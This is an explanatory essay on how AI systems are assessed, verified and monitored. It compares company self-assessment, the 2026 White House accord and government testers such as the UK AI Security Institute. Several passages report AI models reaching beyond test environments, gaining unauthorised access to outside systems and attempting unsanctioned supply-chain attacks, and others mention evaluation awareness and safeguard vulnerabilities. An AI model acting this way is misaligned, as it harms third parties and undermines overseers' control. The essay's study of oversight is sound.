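# Assessment, verification and monitoring capacities in AI governance

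## What assessment, verification and monitoring are, and why principles need them

To govern artificial intelligence (AI), an institution must be capable of assessment, verification and monitoring. Assessment means finding out what an AI system can do, how it behaves and what effects it has. Verification means checking whether a specific claim about a system, or about the company behind it, is true. Monitoring means observing either one system in use or the whole field of AI over time (the latter is called ecosystem monitoring). Other industries have long had equivalents. Laboratories crash-test cars, accountants check company accounts, and medicines agencies collect reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale. The equivalents for AI are newer and less developed, and people disagree about whether AI companies, governments, private auditors or the organisations that deploy the systems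 should run them.

Assessment, verification and monitoring are needed to put AI principles into practice. Almost every country now endorses some list of principles, usually including fairness, transparency and accountability, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology. Brian Tse of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, who took part in the discussions behind the report, remarked that there were more rules for the food safety of dumplings than for AI. Participants thought the principles would stay aspirational until they were turned into tests and independent checks, with institutions to enforce the results.

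### The comparison with medicine

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) tried to explain the gap. By then at least 84 public and private initiatives had published AI principles, and the lists were converging on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. The European Commission's expert group, for instance, settled on respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Mittelstadt argued that this resemblance offers little reassurance, because principles work in medicine thanks to four things that AI development lacks.

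Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and they owe the patient a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. Most AI developers work for companies whose fiduciary duties are to shareholders, and nobody in the process is in a position equivalent to a patient's. This matters when following a principle costs money or when two principles conflict. A doctor and patient fundamentally want the same thing, so they can work out together what a principle requires. A developer, the firm that buys its system and the people the system scores may want different things, so deciding what fairness requires becomes a contest among them. Mittelstadt anticipates the objection that hospitals have budgets and drug companies have shareholders too. He answers that both are strictly regulated to protect patients from those pressures, and that AI had no unified equivalent.

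Medicine also has a long record of turning its failures into written standards. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi human experiments, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in the Tuskegee syphilis study. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847 and has since moved from paternalism towards respect for patient autonomy. A medical board can therefore judge a difficult case against a detailed account of what makes a good doctor. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such shared account. They may also never learn of the harm they do, because a design choice in a scoring system can hurt someone far away, years later, and is hard to trace to anyone on a large team.

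Medicine also turns its principles into daily practice through ethics committees, accreditation, licensing boards and accumulated precedents. Mittelstadt describes this translation as a series of steps, from principle to mid-level norm to concrete requirement. Each step requires a value choice, so agreement on the principle does not guarantee agreement on the requirement. Two firms can commit to fairness and still build systems to incompatible specifications, because fairness is what philosophers call an "essentially contested concept", one on which people hold rival views sincerely and for good reasons. Methods for building values into technology exist, but researchers have tried them mostly in universities, where deadlines and profit matter less.

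The last difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can lose a licence or face a malpractice suit. Software engineers in most countries need no licence, and their professional associations can do little more than expel them. Evidence suggests that codes without sanctions have little effect. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the ethics code of the ACM, a large association of computing professionals, had little effect on the decisions of engineers and students, and a meta-analysis, a pooling of earlier studies, in which the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

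The European Union's AI Act now imposes a legal duty of the kind Mittelstadt found missing. As Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues noted in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2025), it obliges providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The problem of method remains, since Reuel and colleagues also found little technical clarity about how to carry out such evaluations reliably.

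The analogy has limits. Kettles are reasonably safe because standards set limits, laboratories test against them, and authorities can withdraw bad products from sale, not because we rely on the professional conscience of the people who make them. AI could be regulated in the same way without becoming a profession. Mittelstadt's recommendations partly follow this approach. They include documentation of models and datasets and independent ethical auditing, but they also include licences for developers of high-risk systems such as facial recognition for the police.

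On either route, a principle takes effect only if someone turns it into a requirement, someone tests a system against that requirement, the test produces a finding, and the finding has a consequence for somebody.

### Six capacities and four targets

Reuel and colleagues, a group of 33 researchers, mapped the technical work that such a chain needs. They sort it into six capacities.

| Capacity | What it enables an institution to do |
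|---|---|
| Assessment | Find out what a system can do, how it behaves and how it affects people |
| Access | Reach what an evaluator needs to see or use, such as the model, its internal workings, data and records, without unacceptable costs to privacy |
| Verification | Check whether a specific claim about a system or its developer is true |
| Security | Keep unauthorised people from stealing, using or tampering with a system |
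| Operationalisation | Turn a principle or legal duty into a requirement that someone can test |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Follow how AI as a whole is developing, who uses it and with what effects |

Institutions can apply these capacities to four targets: data, compute (the chips and processing time that AI needs), models and algorithms, and deployment (a system in real use). Assessment, access, verification and security each take a different form for each target, which gives sixteen combinations. For example, verification of compute includes confirming the location of an exported chip, and security of models includes preventing their theft. Operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring span all four targets. The catalogue contains 101 sample research questions for disciplines including cryptography and statistics.

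Training data illustrates how assessment differs from verification. An evaluator who asks what data a model was trained on is doing assessment. The question is open, and the answer may include things nobody was looking for, such as pirated books or medical records. In verification, the checker has to confirm or refute a specific claim, such as a developer's statement that it trained a model on the dataset it has handed over. Inspecting that dataset is not enough, because the developer may have used a different one. Researchers have designed a protocol that lets a developer prove that particular data produced a particular model. Reuel and colleagues list its weaknesses, which include that the developer must disclose its data, its code and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and that the proof can still miss a small quantity of harmful data.

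Incident databases are one example of ecosystem monitoring. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, have each developed one that logs news articles about harm involving AI. A regulator can use them to see which failures recur. But the databases contain only what reporters found out, and the entries lack details an investigator would need to establish the cause, such as the exact model and the safeguards in place.

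Reuel and colleagues use "monitoring" only for tracking the field as a whole. They place tracking a single system after its release mainly under assessment of deployment and verification of systems that change. This should also count as monitoring, because developers update their models frequently and often without notice, so a test result from March may describe a system that is no longer available in June.

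Operationalising a principle tends to mean choosing a proxy. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The aim was to track the models most likely to be dangerous, using a number that companies could report and officials could compare with a limit. Reuel and colleagues point out that this number is an imperfect proxy for danger, because a smaller model with well-chosen training can outperform a larger one.

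Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the capacities in their scheme overlap and do not cover everything, and that there is no ground truth against which to test the sorting. Some of the aims conflict, because broad access for outsiders can weaken a system's security. Some of the tools could be misused. For example, hardware that reveals who is training very large models could also help a government spy on people who use the same chips for ordinary purposes. Many of the tools do not exist yet. Even if they all worked, Reuel and colleagues write, AI governance would not be "solved", because technical tools do not settle political questions such as how much say the countries that AI affects should have in international decisions.

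Reuel and colleagues leave a company's internal processes out of their list of targets because they consider the difficulties there mostly non-technical. But much of what an auditor might want to know about an AI company concerns those processes, such as who can delay a release, whether staff can raise concerns, and whether the safety team finished its tests before the launch.

### Evaluation, audit, assurance and conformity assessment

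Laws, standards and official guides use an older vocabulary for similar activities, and the terms do not line up neatly with the capacities.

In AI research, an evaluation is usually a form of assessment that consists of a test or set of tests on a model. It can end with only a result, such as the share of tasks the model completed. An audit is a structured examination of evidence against stated criteria, and it must report whether the evidence meets them. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) distinguishes a bias audit, which examines a system's inputs and outputs for unfair bias, from a compliance audit, which examines whether an organisation follows its own policies, outside regulations and the law.

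Assurance came into AI from accountancy. The department uses the word to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system deserves trust. The result is justified confidence, and the word also covers the services that provide it. The department ties assurance closely to technical standards, which are agreed ways of doing or measuring something, arguing that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". This requirement is hard to meet for AI. Reuel and colleagues found that existing standards for AI risk often lack the detail an assessor would need to judge compliance objectively.

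Conformity assessment has a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, which the department uses and which fits product law, it is the procedure that shows a product meets the relevant requirements before it goes on the market. BSI, the British standards body, uses the wide sense, which covers any process of demonstrating that something does or does not fulfil specified requirements. This includes testing, inspection, certification, accreditation and verification, though Reuel and colleagues treat verification as a capacity in its own right. The second edition of the international vocabulary standard, ISO (2020), added definitions of verification, impartiality and independence, which the 2004 edition lacked. "Formal verification" is narrower than verification and means establishing, often by mathematical proof, that a system satisfies a requirement. Engineers have applied it to neural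 networks that help drones avoid collisions, but hardly at all to today's large models.

Standards bodies also sort checks by who does them. In a first-party check, the supplier examines its own product, as when a software vendor tests its own hiring tool. In a second-party check, a customer or someone else with an interest in using the product examines it, as when an employer tries the tool before buying. In a third-party check, a body independent of both, such as an outside laboratory, examines it. BSI allows any of the three to carry out conformity assessment, but ISO, the international standards body, reserves the word "certification" for written assurance from an independent body. A vendor that advertises a completed conformity assessment may therefore have done all the work itself, whereas a certificate should come from an independent body. Accreditation is an assessment of the organisations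 that do the checking. In Britain a single national body, UKAS, judges whether testing and certification bodies are competent and impartial.

### From fair hiring to a failed test

In an invented example, an employer buys software that screens job applicants. This makes the employer a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system made by another. The principle is that hiring should be fair. To make it testable, a regulator requires that the tool's selection rate for either group be at least 0.8 times its rate for the other. Over three months, 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool selects 60 of the men and 42 of the women.

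- Selection rate for men: 60 / 200 = 30%
- Selection rate for women: 42 / 200 = 21%
- Ratio: 21 / 30 = 0.70

The tool fails because it is six women short. With the men's rate at 30%, the women's rate would have to reach 24%, or 48 women.

Assessment produced that figure, but a good assessor would go on to ask why women score lower. The tool may mark down gaps in employment, which are more common among people who have raised children. The assessor might also look at older applicants, or ask whether the questionnaire discourages some people from applying. The requirement covers none of this, and an evaluator who only calculated the ratio would miss it.

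Now suppose the vendor had told the employer that its own test gave a ratio of 0.89. Verification means checking that claim. The checker obtains the records and finds that the vendor left out 10 men and 50 women who never finished the questionnaire. Without them, the rates are 60 out of 190 for men (31.6%) and 42 out of 150 for women (28%), which gives a ratio of 0.89. The vendor's arithmetic is correct, but whether its claim is true depends on who counts as an applicant. If the regulator never defined that, the checker has no standard for judging the claim. The checker should also confirm that the vendor tested the same version of the tool that the employer is using.

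The vendor changes the tool, and in the next quarter it selects 60 of 200 men and 51 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.85, so it passes. Two quarters later, after a software update, it selects 60 men and 45 women, and the ratio is 0.75. Only someone who was still counting would notice the drop. Monitoring across the field can also reveal problems that no single employer could see. If a hundred small firms use the same tool and each has a dozen applicants, none of them can tell bias from chance, but a regulator that pools their records can.

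Depending on the rules, an employer whose hiring tool fails a test might have to stop using it, repair it, pay a fine or justify its use. US practice has favoured justification. According to an article in the National Law Review, an employer whose procedure has an "adverse impact" on some group could still show that the procedure was related to the job and necessary for the business under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the federal framework for employment tests. New York City has gone further for software and made bias audits of hiring tools a legal requirement.

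The counts and the division in this example are measurements, but much of the rest is judgement. Nothing in statistics makes 0.8 the right threshold, and at 0.7 the original tool would have passed. Comparing men with women, rather than younger women with older ones, was also a choice. So was using a ratio instead of a test of statistical significance, and the two can lead to different conclusions. If the tool treated both groups alike, a standard test gives about a 4% chance of a gap at least as large as the one between 30% and 21%. With half as many applicants and the same rates, the ratio is still 0.70, but the chance rises to about 14%, too high for most statisticians to count the gap as firm evidence.

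The most fundamental choice is what to compare. Suppose that 100 of the men and 70 of the women were qualified for the job, and that the tool selected only qualified people. It then chose 60 of the 100 qualified men and 42 of the 70 qualified women, or 60% of each group. The tool treats the groups identically by that measure but discriminates by the regulator's. More data will not settle which notion of fairness is right, and an assessor who reports one figure without naming the alternative has taken a side. It would still matter how the employer defined "qualified" and whether that definition was fair. The UK department's outline of a bias audit includes the question "Is some bias acceptable?", which is not for a laboratory to decide.

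The 0.8 threshold is a real one, known in the United States as the four-fifths rule, and in 2026 it became the subject of a political fight. In June the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives the US government legal opinions, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. It objected to disparate-impact liability, under which employers can be liable for unequal outcomes they did not intend. According to the Justice Department, the threat of this liability had pressured employers into racial discrimination. The EEOC, the federal agency for employment discrimination, proposed to rescind the guidelines, and by October the proposal was at the White House for review, as reported in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

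None of this changes how adverse impact is calculated. Another article in the National Law Review points out that adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method for measuring whether outcomes differ across groups, not a legal theory. The government can change whether the analysis is required and what consequences follow from its results, but even there its reach may be limited. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argued that disparate-impact liability would outlast the guidelines. In Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026), experts told employers to keep running the analysis.

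## The view that AI companies should check themselves and publish the results

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have in-house teams that test new models before release and publish some of what they find. Some people think this arrangement should broadly continue. Companies would do the checking, bring in outside help where they see a use for it, and publish the results so that everyone else can judge the work.

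The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, sets out the industry's own version of this view in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It says outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" a developer's internal safety processes.

### Why a company might be the best judge of its own model

A model's developers know how they trained it and where it tends to fail. An outsider repeating one of their tests needs a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which the Forum admits is often difficult to arrange. Even then the results may differ, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

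Developers can also test earlier than an outside evaluator who gets access two weeks before launch. They can examine a partly trained model and change the rest of its training, or check a finished model before their own staff start using it.

Another argument for self-assessment is secrecy. A full description of how a safeguard works also shows people how to get round it. Some tests need a version of the model with fewer safeguards, and each extra organisation with access to that version increases the risk that something will go wrong. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and to show beforehand that they can protect it.

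The last argument is that companies can act faster than legislators. Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) pointed out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that most measures in one draft US bill, the SAFE AI Act, would take 18 months to come into effect.

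The Forum still gives outsiders three jobs. They can confirm a company's results by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning, try their own methods (including attacks on the safeguards), or supply expertise the company lacks, for example in biosecurity. But the developer decides when to call them in and how thorough their checks are. The Forum also reported that few organisations could do this work rigorously and securely. If so, requiring outside checks on every model would have led to delays or poor checks. This shortage is a good argument for not moving too fast in 2025, but it only weakly supports leaving things as they are, since organisations can grow if there is demand for their work.

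### One model's route to release

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 shows how self-assessment works in practice. The two are the same model with different safeguards. (Version 5.2 followed in November with the same arrangement.)

The process starts with the framework, which sets capability thresholds. Each threshold describes something dangerous that a model might become able to do. The company writes the thresholds in advance so that they are harder to change once a valuable model has crossed one. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

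The tests come next, and a good one targets the step that stops most people from building a weapon. The Forum's example is a set of questions about laboratory procedures, which reviewers would check to make sure that they cover that step. A model might do well on general microbiology and still be little help in the laboratory. Test scores alone did not settle the matter for Anthropic's new model. In its *System Card* (2026), the company judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, and said that it held this judgement "with some uncertainty".

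The result determines the safeguards. Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous model, Claude Fable 5. The new model was the strongest in cybersecurity that the company had released, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests, and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. It made Fable generally available with these restrictions and released Mythos, which has looser restrictions, only to people and organisations it had vetted.

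Under a company framework, the company then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it can decide that it is not. In April 2026, Anthropic chose not to make an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. It instead gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

Finally, the company publishes its results. A system card describes a model at its launch, while a risk report covers the company's models together, including some it has not released, and argues for a conclusion about how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misalignment (models acting on aims their makers did not intend) on eight numbered claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists limitations,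 including the possibility that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is more common than the company believes.

These documents can be candid, with admissions that pure marketing would leave out. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) highlighted Anthropic's admission that it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Anthropic also raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but changed the rating to reflect its uncertainty.

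### The conflict of interest

A company that assesses its own model chooses the thresholds, the tests and the pass mark, and it may lose a great deal of money if the model fails. It can also change the thresholds later. Anthropic's August report covers changes since the previous report to two thresholds, one for the automation of AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be improvements, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether a new threshold is better or just more convenient for the company.

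The move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 of the policy caused a bigger argument. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that it broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, was milder in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It argued that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice, but worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. A company with the flexibility to improve its methods quickly can also drop a promise quickly.

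Defenders of self-assessment reply that reputation, liability and disclosure keep companies in line. There is something to each of these.

Reputation matters to companies that need customers and investors. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But on the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). As the Forum's argument would predict, the people inside the company knew best, but their knowledge did not prevent the harm. A company's reputation suffers only from what becomes public, and these warnings became public after the harm had occurred.

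Liability has a similar timing problem and a worse problem of scale, because no company could pay for a true catastrophe. It is also unclear how far existing law holds developers liable when a model does something they never intended. The SAFE AI Act would make them liable for such actions against third parties, which suggests that its sponsors do not trust existing law to do so.

The case for disclosure is better, because disclosure can open a company's reasoning to outside criticism that the public can read. Anthropic gave non-public material to METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and asked it to review the part of the February 2026 risk report where Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded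 that the report did not adequately support this claim. That conclusion does not show that the risk was high, and METR's later tests of Mythos 5.1 were consistent with Anthropic's low rating for automated AI research.

Such reviews can depend on somebody requesting them. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's own governance structure, to request outside review of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review the draft for omissions and excessive redactions, with access to internal documents, messages and code. According to The Next Web, this review took 24 minutes and began with a statement that Claude had a conflict of interest. GovAI judged that the new reports increase transparency but still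 rely largely on self-reporting.

### Whether companies kept their 2023 promises

The best evidence on voluntary commitments comes from an earlier set of eight, which the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. They included red-teaming (adversarial testing), protecting model weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what models can do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found enough evidence.

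The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Scores were lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, so the results do not show that companies broke half their promises. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies also have the best reasons for secrecy when it comes to security, and some of those that scored zero mostly do not develop models. A high score does not show that a commitment changed what a company did, since the company might have done the same things without it.

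So two years later, nobody outside the companies could tell how far they had kept their commitments. This is a problem for a view that relies on publication to enforce them. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because the White House created no mechanism to monitor them or report progress to the public. They recommend that future commitments state precisely what counts as fulfilment, fit each company's business, and allow the public to verify the results, for instance through a report after six months.

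### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the next major set of US commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (which the White House later listed as SpaceX). All except xAI had made the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon had also made them but did not sign the accord.

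The accord followed a series of incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from hacking other systems;
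- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of the above and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Three of the four layers are inside the company. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. For now the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

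The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, oversees the accord. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it has told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

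The September text had no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and they agreed on some dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
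| Make public a roadmap, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The dates make these commitments more precise than those of 2023. There is less progress on the other recommendations from Wang and colleagues. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, has the same commitments as Anthropic, and the roadmap is the only item that a company must announce. The commitment to a board review is weaker than the rest, because each company promises only that it "will aim to" hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

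The order of the deadlines is also odd. An audit needs criteria, but companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls. Those standards will be internal, so an auditor who relies on them will be checking the company against rules it wrote, and passing will mean little if those rules are lax.

There is also no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and it could release a new model while the auditor is still working. If the auditor finds that the controls are failing, under the accord that finding goes to a committee of the company's board, and the government cannot impose a penalty if the board does nothing.

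## The view that governments should do the testing

Under the White House accord, a company hires its own auditor, and the results go to its board. Supporters of government testing want at least the tests for the gravest risks to be run by a public body that the company neither chooses nor pays. The United Kingdom set up an early one, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have since created similar bodies.

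### What a public body can do

A legislature can give a public body the right to demand documents and access. A private evaluator sees only what its contract with the company allows, and a company with something to hide can refuse to sign.

Governments also know things that private evaluators do not. To find out whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know whether the model's answers are correct, and much of the information needed to judge them is secret. A government can assign this testing to people with security clearances. It can also compare a model's hacking skills with what its intelligence agencies know about real attackers.

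An audit firm that a company selects and pays has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be hired again, whereas a public body has no client to please. A public body also answers to the public, at least in principle, through legislators who can question its director and cut its budget if it does poor work.

But governments want the investment that AI brings, and they want AI for their armed forces, so a minister may find a bad test result as unwelcome as a chief executive would. A public tester also has these advantages only if it has the legal powers, the money and some independence from politicians.

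### How other high-risk industries divide the work

Governments already test some dangerous products themselves and leave others to private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine such arrangements, mostly American, to work out which would suit AI. It divides an audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In civil aviation, the government is heavily involved in all three. For devices that emit radio signals, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors.

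To explain the difference, Stein and colleagues rated each industry on how uncertain its risks are, how badly it could harm outsiders, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Governments tended to do more of the testing where these ratings were high and where a few large companies dominated the market. This makes sense because a government can examine every new airliner, but there are too many new radio devices to test them all, and a faulty one rarely kills anyone.

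For AI, they recommended splitting the work by type of test. Public bodies should be directly involved in tests for critical risks, such as those to national security, when the tests require sensitive information or access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public oversight could audit a company's governance and most of its security. They could also run standard benchmarks, which need only a model's answers.

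How strongly this supports government testing depends on how dangerous AI is. On a scale from 1 to 3 that averages all the study's factors, radio devices scored 1.43, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. AI scored from 1.7 to 2.86, so it could belong near financial products or above nuclear cybersecurity. One purpose of testing is to find out where it belongs. Stein and colleagues argue, in effect, that this uncertainty is a reason to put independence first, which seems right while the worst outcomes are so bad.

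A more serious limitation, which its authors acknowledge, is that the study describes who does the checking in each industry without measuring whether the checking works. A government can be heavily involved on paper and still leave important judgements to the company. In aviation, for example, the US regulator had let Boeing's own employees do part of the safety approval for the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

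Stein and colleagues also estimated how many people a public body would need. They scaled the number of government staff who audit other industries to the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024, about $25 billion. The medical device regime implied 100 to 200 people, aviation 600 to 900, and nuclear cybersecurity 1,250 to 2,000. They concluded that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of people, and called the figures a first, simplistic estimate. The numbers are high partly because testing a model for a single threat could take up to a dozen people.

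Government testing may also be a stage an industry passes through. In several of the nine cases, including aviation and healthcare, public bodies learned from their access to companies, wrote more standardised guidelines, and over time let private auditors take over some of the work.

### Four governments compared

The British figures below come from the AI Security Institute's description of itself. The American ones come from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

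| Government | Main body | Resources | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff | None in law; companies agree to share models |
| United States | CAISSI, in the Commerce Department | $10 million a year | Voluntary testing |
| European Union | AI Office, in the European Commission | Includes 60 outside experts on a scientific panel | Can demand information and model access, and can seek fines |
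| Singapore | Infocomm Media Development Authority, with the AI Verify Foundation | Companies' own staff run the tests | None; companies choose whether to use the tools |

The American budget is about one-eighth of the British one, although most of the companies that both bodies test are American.

### The United Kingdom

AISI, a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before and after their release. Its teams examine whether a model can assist cyberattacks, whether its safeguards stop people from misusing it, whether it behaves as its developer intended, and whether it could copy itself or evade attempts to control it. They also study how AI systems influence people's views. AISI has priority access to computing power through a public programme worth more than £1.5 billion. By the end of 2025, AISI had tested over 30 models,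 according to Longterm Wiki's summary of AISI's annual review.

AISI gets access through voluntary agreements. In the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, for example, the company agreed to deepen its technical work with AISI. In May 2026, Microsoft agreed to collaborate with AISI on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Besides ordinary use of their models, Anthropic and OpenAI have given AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

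With that depth of access, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the safeguards of two OpenAI products, GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI changed its products and filters in response, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. The companies' own checks had missed these flaws, which is the best evidence that a second tester with good access is worth having, though it does not show that the tester has to be a government.

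The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes much of its work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the government released in December 2025, pooled two years of results and found that models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks 50% of the time on average, compared with just over 10% in early 2024. This kind of ecosystem monitoring would be hard for one company to do because it draws on several companies' models. AISI also publishes findings on named models. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, attempted unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators use.

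The obvious objection to government testing is that companies can refuse it. AISI has no client, but it needs the companies' goodwill to get early access, so it too may have a reason to be lenient. The GPT-6 Astra findings suggest that it still publishes unwelcome results. Refusal is the more visible danger, and in September 2026 a refusal came from an unexpected source.

The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI, Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The interruption ended after 17 days,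 when the administration changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that American developers could again share models with Britain before release.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could give AISI the power to compel access. In October, the British government announced plans to adjust some laws in response to AI security threats (Muncaster, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, 2026). But that power might not have solved the September problem, because an American company would have had to choose between breaking British law and defying its own government, and its offices, staff and biggest contracts are mostly in the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI rely less on early access and do more to build up private testing firms and research into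 verification.

Another common objection is that companies can pay AI researchers far more than a civil service can. AISI pays less than the private sector but has still recruited well, including people who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Access to unreleased models and a public mission seem to make up for some of the difference. If companies stopped sharing these models, AISI could lose some of its appeal to staff as well as its early view of the technology.

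Government testers can also do harm. During a routine cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, made its test environment more secure, and published an analysis of why the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack. AISI deserves credit for the disclosure, but it wrote both the incident report and the analysis, so in this case it was assessing its own work, much as the companies do.

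### The United States

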